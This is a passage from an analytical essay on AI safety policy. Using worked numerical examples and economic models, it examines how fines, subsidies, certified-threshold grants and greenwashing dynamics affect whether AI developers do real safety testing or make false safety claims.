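A fine can also help honest developers indirectly, by making claims of safety more believable. The model leaves this out because it holds R fixed. Suppose false pages have made hospitals so sceptical that a claim of safety earns only 8. Firm B would then prefer silence to spending 9 on the work, even if it had the cash. If heavy fines brought R back to 10, Firm B would want to do the work, but it would still be 4 short of the 9 it needs.

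Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, give a different reason for silence. Their firm can't lie about its environmental record, but it can report good results and withhold bad ones. It has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability r, and its manager learns each outcome with probability θ. Suppose the manager knows of one success and one failure. An activist may audit the firm and punish it if it has reported only the success. If the expected punishment at least equals the most the firm could gain by hiding the failure, the firm stops reporting selectively. It then reports both results if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and reports nothing if r is above it.

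At θ = 0.5 the dividing line is about 0.67, so the firms that go quiet are those outsiders already expect to do well. News of a success would add little to their reputation, while admitting a failure would damage it, and outsiders may take their silence to mean that they don't know their own results. At θ = 0.9 the line rises to about 0.91, so fewer firms go quiet when managers are well informed. A respected AI developer that runs few tests might likewise prefer publishing nothing to publishing mixed results. Lyon and Maxwell leave out the firm's choice of environmental projects, so their model can't show whether the punishment makes firms any cleaner.

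In June 2024, Canada's Senate passed a bill requiring companies to back up their claims about protecting the environment using an "internationally recognized methodology". CTV News' *Pathways oilsands group removes website content over anti-greenwashing rules* reported that by the next day the Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's six largest oil sands companies, had removed everything from its website except a notice blaming uncertainty about the new law. The group had spent millions of dollars advertising its commitment to fighting climate change, including a goal of net-zero emissions from production by 2050, but had not yet made a final decision to invest in the $16.5 billion carbon capture network it had proposed. It removed its claims before anyone had paid a fine, and doing so did not require the companies to capture any carbon.

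Other companies seem to have reacted similarly. In National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, Conor Chell, a lawyer at KPMG Law who advises companies on the rules, said that the "vast majority" had removed or significantly revised their disclosures. The government said in its 2025 budget that some parties were also slowing or reversing their environmental efforts, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. A law that took effect in March 2026 removed the requirement to follow an internationally recognised methodology and stopped private parties from bringing some cases, according to the lawyers Kuzma and Rudge (2026).

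This is good evidence that companies delete claims when they fear a penalty, but much weaker evidence that they do less work. Companies that disliked the law had an interest in blaming it, and the government's statement was not a measurement. *Green Trust or Green Hush?* (Beaulieu, Fairley-Beam and Lemarié, 2026) describes much of the concern about the rules as overstated.

Some silent companies are doing the work. A scholar of greenwashing who wrote about the Canadian dispute in Corporate Knights uses the word "greenhushing" only for companies that take real environmental action and keep quiet about it. Up to a quarter of firms do this, according to a study reported by Callaway Climate Insights. No developer in the small model would do safety work silently, because R is the only return on it. But if the work also saved Firm A 5 in refunds, it would be worth its cost of 4 even if Firm A never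 mentioned it. So an outsider who sees a company delete its safety page can't tell whether the company was lying or is just being cautious.

### Fines that a developer cannot pay

A fine of 20 is four times Firm B's cash. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full for harm they have caused. A liability larger than their assets deters them no more than losing those assets would.

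Suppose the regulator can seize only 5 from Firm B. The expected fine is then 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, whether F is 20, 40 or 4,000. The first condition becomes 9 − s ≤ 1 + 1.25, so the subsidy must be at least 6.75. The advance of 4 that worked before now fails, because pretending yields 7.75 and investing yields only 5. Of the required 6.75, Firm B needs 4 to afford the work, and the other 2.75 makes investing as profitable as pretending.

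Better detection would help a little. If the regulator caught every pretender, the expected fine would rise to 5, and a subsidy of 3 would satisfy the first condition, though Firm B would still need 4 in advance. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for treating low detection and insolvency as separate problems, though other writers had treated them as one. The distinction matters here because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection only if the developer can pay it.

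For a firm with large assets, the problem matters only in a large catastrophe, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines insurance for the most advanced AI systems. A small developer can face it even with an ordinary fine. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem among providers of AI legal services, many of which are early-stage companies with limited funds. These discussions of AI are theoretical, but the 2025 paper cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability.

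Shavell also found that the form of liability matters. Suppose that an injurer (anyone who might cause an accident) has $30,000, and that $7,000 of care would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 25 percent to 5 percent. The care is worthwhile for society because it prevents $20,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays after any accident, careful or not. Care would therefore save it only 20 percent of $30,000, or $6,000, which is less than the care costs, so it takes none. Under a negligence rule, a careful injurer pays nothing, so care saves it 25 percent of $30,000, or $7,500, and it takes care. A claim penalty resembles the negligence rule if the regulator makes no mistakes, because a developer that does the work escapes the fine. A poor developer may therefore respond to a claim penalty when it would ignore strict liability for accidents, provided it can afford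 the work.

One remedy for accidents is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that can observe care would, for example, charge an injurer $5,000 with care and $25,000 without it, which makes spending $7,000 on care worthwhile. If the insurer can't observe care, it has to charge the same premium either way, and an injurer with full cover has no financial reason to take care. Insurance is also a poor fit for penalties on deliberate lies because, as Shavell notes, a contract may be void if it covers conduct that goes against public policy.

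The government could instead require developers to own enough to pay the fine. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such requirements can exclude people with few assets from activities they ought to be able to take part in. Firm B would be one of the first excluded, even though its safety work would have been profitable. For false claims, holding the company's directors personally liable is more promising, because they have assets of their own and decide what the company publishes. Shavell's 1986 paper argues generally for extending liability to people who can control the injurer. It also mentions criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money left to lose.

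### Lost customers, wrongful fines and taxes

The results also change if a developer that is caught loses the reward. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) makes a similar assumption: customers reject the products of a developer found to have ignored safety precautions, and it receives no benefit. In the small model, a pretender would then keep R only with probability 1 − p, and the first condition becomes:

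C − s ≤ k + p(F + R)

With the original numbers, the right-hand side rises from 6 to 8.5. A subsidy of 0.5 would now give Firm B enough reason to invest, but the firm would still need 4 in advance. Losing customers also deters a developer with few assets, because customers can leave without seizing anything. If the regulator can take only 5 from Firm B, the required subsidy falls from 6.75 to 4.25. This works only if customers hear about the false claim and can still withdraw, which a hospital that has paid for three years in advance may not be able to do.

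A regulator can also fine an honest developer by mistake. Call the chance of this e. Investing then yields R − C + s − eF, and the first two conditions become:

C − s ≤ k + (p − e)F

C − s ≤ R − eF

The fine now appears in both conditions, and in the second it discourages safety work. If e is 0.1, Firm A, which has been investing without any help, continues to do so only if the fine F is between 20 and 60. It would rather pretend below 20 and stay silent above 60. Becker's cheap policy of catching few offenders and punishing them harshly could therefore make the most careful developer the first to stop investing. At a fine of 40, Firm C would need a subsidy of 7 instead of 3.

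The chance of such mistakes depends partly on how the law is written. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, observes that a rule written in general terms does not tell people what they must do to avoid liability, so a judge or jury has to decide in each case. A penalty limited to facts that can be checked would largely avoid this problem, so a regulator could set a large fine with less risk to honest developers.

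The example has so far ignored the cost of raising money for the subsidy. Suppose that collecting 1 in tax does an extra 0.3 of damage to the economy by discouraging work and investment. The 4 that goes to Firm B is a transfer, so the country loses only the extra 1.2, plus the 9 of staff time and computing power used for the work. If the work prevents more than 10.2 of harm, it is worth paying for even if Firm B's new contracts all come at a competitor's expense. If Firm A also collects 4 for work it was going to do anyway, the country loses another 1.2 and gets no extra safety.

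A loan could save most of this money. With the fine at 40, Firm B would earn 1 by doing the work and lose 1 by pretending, so it only needs to borrow 4, which it can repay out of its reward. The same loan would fail with a fine of 20, because Firm B would rather pretend. It would also fail if the regulator could seize only 5, however large the fine. So a government could offer loans to developers that could pay the fine and keep its grants for those that could not.

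The model also treats safety work as all or nothing. In Tsoy's model, a firm can buy any amount, and the accident costs that training can remove are proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety-training data. Suppose β is one half and n is proportional to spending. If Firm B spent its own 5, those costs would be only about a third higher than if it spent the full 9. A funder that paid only for the complete programme would get nothing from Firm B unless it paid in advance. If it also rewarded a smaller verified programme, it could get most of the benefit without lending or advancing any money.

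## Which developers to subsidise, and on what condition

The advance that let Firm B do its safety work looked harmless because Firm B had no competitors in the small model. In a race, a subsidy to one developer also changes what its rivals do. A chatbot company with cheaper computing power could test more thoroughly, but it could also release new versions faster, and a rival might then skip tests to keep up. A funder would have to look at both companies to know whether its money had made anyone safer.

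Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager study this problem in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. The competing firms in Tsoy's model have identical costs, but in this paper's model they can differ in ability and in how much they worry about a disaster.

### How the model works

Each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit. It uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and an amount Xₛ to improve safety, which produce:

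p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

B and A measure how good the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how quickly extra computing power improves the results. The most important number is θ (theta), which measures how strongly safety trades off against performance. If θ is 1, a system that performs 10 percent better is about 9 percent less safe unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is 0, better performance doesn't reduce safety. θ can also be negative, for example where customers refuse to buy anything unsafe, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

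The safety score s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A score of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of s/(1 + s) = 0.9. The chance that nobody causes a disaster, σ, is the product of these probabilities across all developers. Developer i wins the race with probability qᵢ, which is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. Winning is worth 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs developer i an amount dᵢ. Its expected payoff is therefore:

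σqᵢ − (1 − σ)dᵢ − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

Because σ is a product, a careless developer can cause a disaster even if it loses the race. Jensen and colleagues also solve a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster, and some of their advice changes.

The equations have no neat general solution, so the researchers used a computer to find equilibria for many combinations of values and checked whether each pattern held. They describe the results as robust observations about the model rather than proofs. The model also assumes that the funder and the developers know everything about one another, and that any developer can buy as much computing power as it wants, so it includes no resource-constrained developers.

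### Two identical firms

The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from the paper. Winning is worth $100 million, and a disaster costs each of two identical firms $100 million. α, β, B and θ are 1 and A is 6, so a firm's safety score is six times the ratio of its safety computing to its performance computing.

In equilibrium, each firm spends $12.15 million on safety and $8.1 million on performance. Its score is 6 × 12.15/8.1 = 9, so the chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. Each firm wins half the time, and its expected profit in millions is 0.81 × 50 − 0.19 × 100 − 20.25 = 1.25. If either firm moved $2 million between safety and performance, in either direction, it would expect to lose about $0.2 million instead.

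If a funder halves the price of computing power for both firms, each still spends $20.25 million of its own money but gets twice as much computing power for both safety and performance. The funder spends $40.5 million in total. The AI becomes more capable, but the firms remain tied and the ratio of safety to performance is the same, so the chance of no disaster stays at 81 percent.

That exact balance depends on θ. If a firm multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its safety score changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β at 1, doubling both kinds of computing would double the score if θ were 0 and halve it if θ were 2. For identical firms, the paper finds that cheaper computing power raises safety if θ is below α/β and lowers it if above. A funder therefore needs some idea of θ before it offers a general discount. The paper gives little evidence of its size. It cites some benchmarks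 on which safety improves with computing power in roughly the assumed way, but notes that far less research exists on this than on performance.

If the funder halves the price for only one firm, that firm wins about 65 percent of the time and its score rises from 9 to about 10.4, while its rival's score falls slightly, to 8.9. The chance of no disaster rises to 82 percent, and the funder spends $18.8 million. This is better than subsidising both firms, but the return is small, and the result could be worse with a stronger trade-off.

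### The leader, the laggard or neither

A funder that can help only one of two unequal firms might prefer the weaker one, because a developer struggling to keep up will be the first to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues tested this with a subsidy that halved the price of computing power and two firms, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance (B twice as high).

If θ is low and either firm can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive firm. Safety is then fairly cheap and both firms are willing to buy it, but subsidising the leader would widen the gap between them and push the less productive firm to skimp on safety. If θ is high, both firms are reluctant to spend on safety. Subsidising the less productive firm then narrows the gap and intensifies the race, while subsidising the leader takes some pressure off it and lets it spend more on safety.

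At moderately high values of θ, the best policy in the simulations is to subsidise only the more productive firm. At still higher values, it is best to subsidise neither firm, though subsidising the more productive one is still better than subsidising its rival or both. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive firm is better than subsidising its rival whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which better performance makes safety harder.

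According to the paper, a high θ is probably the more likely case. If so, the funder should either help the firm that is already ahead or keep its money, and either choice would be hard to defend to the public. But the comparison covers only unrestricted discounts, and subsidising the laggard does badly in the simulations because the laggard can spend the money on catching up.

### Should a funder back the careful firm?

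In some cases but not others, the model supports subsidising whichever developer worries more about safety, which is probably what most people would do. The answer depends partly on what "worries" means.

One kind of careful developer believes that safety is hard to achieve. In the paper's example, the true value of A is 10. One firm knows this, while the other thinks A is higher and so overestimates how much a little safety work achieves. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the first firm is always better when the second is sufficiently overconfident, but helping the second can be safer when it is only somewhat overconfident. If any firm can cause a disaster, helping the first firm is not always better even when the second is very overconfident, because the second is still dangerous when it loses.

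Another kind of careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster, so its d is higher. Subsidising the careful firm is more often the wrong choice in this case. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with twice its rival's d is the worse one to subsidise at every value of θ shown. If the funder helps the careful firm, the other firm cuts safety to keep up, and the careful firm may be unable to make up for it because its own score can't cancel its rival's risk. If the funder helps the less careful firm instead, that firm is under less pressure to race, and the careful firm cuts its own safety work by much less in response.

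Jensen, who posts online as quevivasbien, explored further cases in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*. It was usually better for the careful firm to pay the higher price, even when it was also better at producing safety. But if the careful firm was also more productive at improving performance, giving it the lower price was better over a middle range of θ, which shrank as the difference in concern between the firms grew. Jensen isn't entirely sure what drives this pattern, but suspects it comes from the assumption that a firm can cause a disaster without winning. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the most capable developer can cause a disaster, and a developer that knows it can't lead drops out.

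These results are a weak basis for paying careless developers. They depend on the shape of the race, and rewarding a lack of concern would encourage every developer to show less concern, an effect the model leaves out because it assumes the funder already knows each firm's type. But the results are a good reason to doubt a grant programme that picks the most responsible developer and gives it money to spend as it likes. The funder would need to know how rivals would respond and which developer was responsible, and developers have every reason to claim that they are responsible.

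### Enough money to end the race

If the price of computing power falls far enough for one firm but not for its rival, the chance of no disaster approaches 100 percent at every strength of trade-off that the paper tests. The rival can no longer compete in practice, so the subsidised firm can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap computing power on safety. But a subsidy that is too small may do harm, because as the price falls, safety often drops before it rises, unless θ is low.

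The funder achieves this safety by removing competition. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, says that safety tends to be higher when one firm has an overwhelming advantage and can be especially low when one firm is only slightly ahead. The model includes disasters but not customers' losses when only one company remains. A health service that funded one chatbot company until its competitors closed would have no alternative supplier if the company raised its prices or let its standards fall.

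The result also depends on the prize being fixed. Developers in the model care only about winning, so a firm with no rivals gains nothing from a more capable system. Jensen and colleagues note that the result is no longer strictly true if developers also value reaching advanced AI sooner for its own sake. This is a serious limitation, since a company without competitors would still earn more from a more capable chatbot.

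A government could avoid choosing a winner by paying for safety research that all developers can use. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this may not end the dangerous race. In the model, disaster becomes possible once the most capable system moves beyond what current safety knowledge can handle. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance beyond that level, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed of development. Shared research may still lower the risk at any given moment, but firms can offset this by developing faster.

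### Earmarked money and displaced spending

A funder worried about the race might insist that developers spend its money only on safety. This condition can achieve less than it seems to, because developers might have spent some of that amount on safety anyway.

Suppose a funder gives one firm in the example a $5 million grant for safety computing, on which the firm already planned to spend $12.15 million. The firm can spend the grant, add $7.15 million of its own and show the funder genuine receipts for every dollar. Its safety spending is still $12.15 million. The next dollar of safety work costs the firm as much as before and brings it the same benefit, so it has no reason to buy more. The grant simply replaces $5 million of the firm's own money, which the firm can spend on something else.

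A discount works better than a fixed sum because it also lowers the cost of the next unit. If the funder pays half the price of all safety computing for both firms, each firm's safety score rises to about 11.3 and the chance of no disaster rises to 84.5 percent. But there is still displacement:

| Per firm | Before | With half-price safety computing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own spending on safety | $12.15 million | $10.26 million |
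| Funder's spending on safety | $0 | $10.26 million |
| Total spending on safety | $12.15 million | $20.52 million |
| Spending on performance | $8.1 million | $10.85 million |

The funder pays $10.26 million per firm but gets only $8.37 million of extra safety work, because the firm cuts its own safety spending by $1.89 million. The firm also spends $2.75 million more on performance. An accountant would have no grounds to object, since the firm did spend the discount on safety.

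Displacement is a much smaller problem with a developer that cannot pay for testing itself. Firm B was going to run no tests, so an advance that it could spend only on testing would displace nothing. Fairness is one reason to aim earmarked grants at resource-constrained developers, but the main reason is that more of the money funds testing that would not otherwise happen.

A funder could try to avoid displacement by paying only for safety spending above last year's level. A developer that expected this would have a reason to spend very little this year.

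### Paying for a certified level of safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager went on to compare three things that a government or other third party could do. Jensen summarises the follow-up in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*:

- It could offer a subsidy that developers may use only for safety research.
- It could offer a subsidy on all spending, available only to developers whose plans an auditor certifies as meeting a threshold level of safety.
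- It could impose a penalty on developers that fail the audit.

All three generally did better than a discount on computing power that developers could use as they liked. The threshold subsidy and the penalty could be significantly more effective than the safety-only subsidy, in both safety and cost. The summary includes no figures, but the two-firm example shows how this can happen.

Suppose an auditor certifies any firm with a safety score of at least 19, which means a 95 percent chance of not causing a disaster. To meet this standard, a firm has to spend about $3.17 on safety for every $1 it spends on performance. A 20 percent discount on all computing power, available only to certified firms, is enough to make both firms comply. The chance that neither firm causes a disaster is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent.

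| Policy | Chance of no disaster | Cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | $0 |
| Half-price computing for both firms | 81.0% | $40.5 million |
| Half-price computing for one firm | 82.0% | $18.8 million |
| Half-price safety computing for both firms | 84.5% | $20.5 million |
| 20 percent discount for both firms, if certified | 90.3% | $11.3 million |
| $5 million penalty for failing the audit | 90.3% | $0 |

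These costs exclude the audits. The certified discount is cheaper than the safety-only discount and achieves more because the firm loses all of it if it falls short of the required safety level. The firm cannot take the money, cut its own safety spending and keep the difference, because the auditor checks the resulting level of safety, not who paid for it.

The penalty costs the funder nothing because both firms comply. It also leaves the firms better off. With both at the higher standard, each expects a profit of $12.8 million, compared with $1.25 million before. Neither would adopt the standard alone, because a firm that did so while its rival carried on as usual would expect to lose $2.7 million. If its rival met the standard, a firm could gain $3.7 million by dropping back, but a $5 million penalty outweighs that gain. Jensen similarly argues that developers in general may prefer severe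 penalties if that is what it takes to stop their competitors from cheating.

A conditional subsidy also spares the funder from having to judge which firm cares more about safety, or predict whether a careful firm will become less careful once it has the money. Any firm qualifies if it will meet the standard after receiving the subsidy. A rival that falls behind can qualify too, so it has less reason to respond recklessly.

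The example makes both conditional policies look better than they should, because the auditor always measures the score correctly. Real auditors would find this very difficult, because existing safety benchmarks agree so poorly with one another. In the follow-up, the auditor also certifies spending plans, which a developer might later change. The penalty is a conduct penalty, so these results may not apply to fines for false claims.

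Neither policy would do much for Firm B, which would fail the audit for lack of money unless a funder paid in advance.

### When firms have fixed budgets

Firms in Jensen and colleagues' model can buy as much as they want at the going price, but firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race to artificial general intelligence have fixed resources. The second model is closer to the position of a developer that is short of money, though it is not about small companies.

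Extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe in that model only if the number of competitors is below a critical level, where a firm can expect to gain from developing the technology. Above that level, firms expect the technology to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

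A funder would therefore want to count the competitors before offering general support. Dziuda suggests limiting their number and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. This fits the result that a very large subsidy to one firm can make a race safer, though both approaches reduce competition. The economists also see some merit in a cautious public project, which could develop the technology more safely and lead private firms to slow down. In some circumstances, this might be a better use of public money than trying to change the behaviour of firms that are already racing.

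It is hard to tell which side of the critical number the AI industry is on, because that depends on how much firms value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe, and neither is easy to measure. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases the risk because each firm puts a larger share into speed. So a programme that funded many new developers for the sake of fairness could increase the risk, even if all of them were well-meaning, unless it tied the money to safety work.

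### What research grants did for small firms

There is much better evidence on whether grants help small technology companies than on whether they make AI safer. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied US Department of Energy grants under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and those above a cut-off received money. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should have been similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

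An early-stage grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later receiving venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported a rise from 10 to 19 percent. The grants also had large effects on patents and revenue, and all these effects were stronger for companies that were shorter of money.

The think tank ITIF (2017) explained the results by saying that a grant pays for work and that winning one impresses investors. Howell considers the second explanation unlikely and concludes that the money mattered because companies used it to show that their technology worked. If that is right, a safety programme that gave small developers a badge but no money would miss most of the benefit.

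Larger grants did far less. Nine months after the first award, winners could apply for another $1 million. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's review of her own research, reports that this second grant had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Nearly 40 percent of the first-stage winners did not apply, and companies that had received venture capital were especially likely not to. The rules barred companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors, which seems to have put off some of the most promising. Among larger firms that won many awards, the grants appeared to displace private investment.

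Some US Air Force competitions specified the technology wanted in great detail, while others let companies propose anything the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition increased a company's chances of attracting venture capital and of having the military adopt its technology, but winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either. A funder of safety work might similarly benefit from letting a chatbot company propose how to find dangerous replies, since the company may know about failures the funder has never considered. But an open programme makes it harder to specify in advance what the company has to prove.

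This is good evidence that a modest early grant can change what a small, cash-poor company does, and it supports the view that some developers would do useful work if they had the money. It is much weaker evidence that they would do safety work, because the companies used the grants to develop products they hoped to sell, and most of the measured outcomes benefited the companies themselves. A safety evaluation mainly benefits other people, so a developer might take the same grant and spend as little of it on testing as the rules allowed. The chatbot company is most like Howell's grant winners if a completed evaluation would win it hospital contracts.

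### Ordinary costs with a new label

A developer can also take safety money without doing any more safety work by relabelling existing costs as safety spending. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of relabelling among Chinese companies that claimed tax relief for research.

The relief, called InnoCom, gave qualifying high-technology firms an income tax rate of 15 percent. The standard rate was 33 percent for domestic firms before 2008 and 25 percent afterwards. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. After 2008, this was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large ones. Suppose a medium-sized firm had sales of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million, and spent 3 million on real research, 1 million less than it needed to qualify. If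 it could report 1 million of office costs as research and met the other requirements, its tax bill would fall from 2.5 million to 1.5 million.

Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold, as one would expect if they were aiming for the tax cut. They could have reached it by doing more research. But Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled from these other expenses. They found no sign that firms were also relabelling other kinds of cost or shifting sales between years.

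The programme still increased real research, so relabelling is not a reason to abandon subsidies, but it does affect which kind to choose. An ordinary tax credit, which pays a little for each unit of research, gets more research for the money if firms have little reason to relabel. A threshold can work better when relabelling is common, because fewer firms apply than for an ordinary credit, which every firm can claim, and tax officials can check each one more closely. A larger tax cut or a lower threshold tends to attract less productive firms with more reason to relabel.

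American tax credits for investors in new companies had a similar problem. According to NBER, they increased the number of these investments by about 18 percent but did not appear to produce more high-technology companies or jobs. This was partly because company insiders and founders' relatives, who would probably have invested anyway, counted their stakes as "angel" investments.

Relabelling could be even easier in AI. Proposals such as AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* include tax credits for safety research, and tax officials would have to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell. A cloud-computing bill shows how many hours a developer bought but not whether it used them to look for dangerous replies or to improve the product. Better scores on safety benchmarks would not prove that the work was safety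 research, since Ren and colleagues found that some of these benchmarks mostly track general capability.

The 24.2 percent figure does not transfer, since it reflects Chinese tax rates, accounting rules and audits, but the remedy might transfer better. Invoices made it difficult for Chinese firms to invent research purchases outright, because the tax authority could check the invoices against the seller's records. A funder that paid for outside clinicians to review a chatbot would have the same protection, while one that paid for "safety staff" would have to rely on the company's own job titles.

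A tax cut is also the wrong kind of help for many resource-constrained developers. A company that makes no profit pays no income tax, so it gains nothing from a lower rate. Even a profitable one gets the money only after it has done the work. InnoCom required small firms to spend twice the share of sales it required of large firms, and gave nothing to a firm that fell just short. A programme with a certified threshold would probably need the same concentrated checking, but for a company in Firm B's position it would also need to pay the testers directly as they work.

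## What penalties do to firms that imitate good conduct

The Chinese firms that relabelled office costs as research were imitating firms that did more research. An AI developer can imitate a careful competitor more easily, by publishing a page about tests it never ran. A claim penalty makes this riskier, but the small model covered only one developer at a time, so it could not show how false pages spread between developers or how they affect a developer whose page is true.

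Models of AI races tend to cover sanctions for unsafe development or broken safety commitments. Economists have studied false claims more fully for environmental and social conduct. In their models, a green firm pays for cleaner production, a brown firm does not, and a greenwashing firm pollutes like a brown one but claims to be green. These three types match the chatbot company's options of investing, staying silent and pretending.

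### How greenwashing spreads

*Why do firms choose to greenwash* (Ille and Sanchez Carrera, 2025) models firms that copy whatever has been paying better than average. In one simulation, a brown firm earns 100, going green costs 60 and pretending to be green costs 40. Customers and investors pay a premium of 75 to any firm they believe is green. A green firm therefore earns 115 and an undetected greenwasher earns 135. A greenwasher that the public catches gets no premium and earns 90, 10 less than a brown firm.

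The chance of detecting greenwashing rises as it becomes more common, because people grow suspicious when many green claims are false. This chance equals the share of green claims that are false minus ν, which measures how well greenwashers imitate green firms. If 80 percent of the claims are false and ν is 0.5, the chance of detection is 30 percent. Greenwashing therefore spreads quickly at first but becomes less profitable as it grows more common.

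At these values, going green and greenwashing pay the same when the chance of detection is 44.4 percent, since 135 − 0.444 × 45 = 115. With ν at 0.5, the chance rises that high only when 94.4 percent of firms are greenwashing. The other 5.6 percent are green, and no firm is openly brown because both alternatives pay more. More generally, if the premium σ is larger than the cost c of going green, the green share settles at:

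x = 1 − ν − (c − μ)/(σ − μ + ρ)

Here μ is the cost of pretending and ρ is the loss if caught, both expressed as fractions of a brown firm's profit, as are all other amounts. If the formula's result is below zero, every firm greenwashes. The next table compares five changes of the same size using the formula.

| Change | Share of firms that are green |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| A detected greenwasher loses 20 instead of 10 | 13.6% |
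| The premium is 85 instead of 75 | 13.6% |
| ν is 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 15.6% |
| Pretending costs 50 instead of 40 | 21.4% |
| Going green costs 50 instead of 60 | 27.8% |

At these values, a subsidy of 10 for firms that really go green achieves more than an extra penalty of 10 for those that pretend. It also costs more, since the funder has to pay every green firm, while a fine brings money in. But fines alone have a limited effect here because greenwashers are so good at avoiding detection. Even if a detected greenwasher lost the whole 100, only about 35 percent of firms would be green.

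The result is very different if the premium doesn't cover the cost of going green. Suppose the premium is 50, so that a green firm earns 90 and a brown firm earns 100. If ν is 0.6 and every firm greenwashes, each has a 40 percent chance of detection and expects to earn 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102. This is more than a brown firm earns, so all firms end up greenwashing. Raising the loss on detection from 10 to 20 cuts a greenwasher's expected earnings to 98, so every firm drops its false claims and becomes openly brown rather than green.

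Ille and Sanchez Carrera conclude that improving transparency can do more than longer or stronger penalties, which may fail to encourage green investment. In their simulations, longer punishment turned greenwashers into brown firms at a premium of 45 and changed very little at 65 or more. But under their formula, a larger penalty does increase the green share when going green is profitable. The case against penalties is therefore much stronger for safety work that loses money than for safety work that customers reward.

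A more detailed version places 2,690 firms on a grid, where each copies only its neighbours. With the premium at 75 and ν at 0.5, about a third of the firms end up green, compared with the 5.6 percent that the formula predicts. Greenwashing spreads through most of the grid and makes the public suspicious, but small clusters of green firms survive and then grow. In another version, going green becomes cheaper with practice and greenwashers need time to learn to avoid detection. All firms then go green eventually, once the premium covers the initial cost. Ille and Sanchez Carrera therefore recommend temporary early subsidies, audited disclosure and coalitions of green companies.

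The case for early subsidies probably applies to AI safety too. Once the chatbot company has written its test conversations and found clinicians to judge them, testing the next version will cost less. The copying process applies less well. The model has thousands of firms that do not look ahead, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and they can plan their responses to one another. The model also assumes that every firm can afford to go green.

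### When stronger demand reduces good conduct

Customers could reward safety more generously, for example if a health service announced that it would favour tested chatbots. In the small model, this raised the reward for honest and false claims equally. Chen (2023) shows in *Talk or Walk the Talk?* that it can also reduce the reward for honest firms.

In one example of Chen's model, a third of the firms can carry out a green project, which does 10 units of good and loses 1 in money. The rest can carry out a brown project, which does 10 units of harm and earns 9. Each firm that goes ahead has to say which kind of project it has, and a false statement costs it c, the chance of exposure multiplied by the sanction. Investors cannot see which kind a firm has, so they pay β for each unit of good they expect from it given what it says, where β measures how much they care about that good.

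If everyone is honest, a green firm receives 10β and a brown firm loses 10β, so a brown firm could gain 20β by lying. Once 20β exceeds c, some brown firms lie. Investors notice that green claims are less reliable and pay less for them, until a brown firm gains exactly c by lying. A green firm then receives c − 10β, so stronger demand (β) reduces what it receives and a higher expected penalty (c) increases it.

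| Strength of demand, β | Expected penalty, c | Brown firms that claim to be green | Reward for a green firm | Does it cover the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | None | 2 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 4 | 25% | 1 | Just |
| 0.4 | 4 | 50% | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 6 | 17% | 2 | Yes |

Doubling demand from 0.2 to 0.4 eliminates the reward for a green firm, because half of the brown firms now make the same claim. Raising the expected penalty from 4 to 6 restores the reward. If the expected penalty were below 2, no level of demand would lead to green investment.

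This is the best theoretical case for claim penalties, because here a penalty leads firms to do good work they would otherwise have abandoned. It also suggests that a health service should be able to catch false claims before it announces a preference for tested chatbots. Chen argues that regulating disclosure matters more than strengthening demand when outcomes are hard to measure, and AI safety is hard to measure.

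The firms that respond to the penalty in the table already had a green project. In an extension, brown firms can pay to adopt green technology. If adoption costs more than the expected penalty for lying, no brown firm adopts, however much investors care, because investors know that a firm would do better to save the money and lie, and so would not believe that it had adopted. The small model's first condition set a similar limit.

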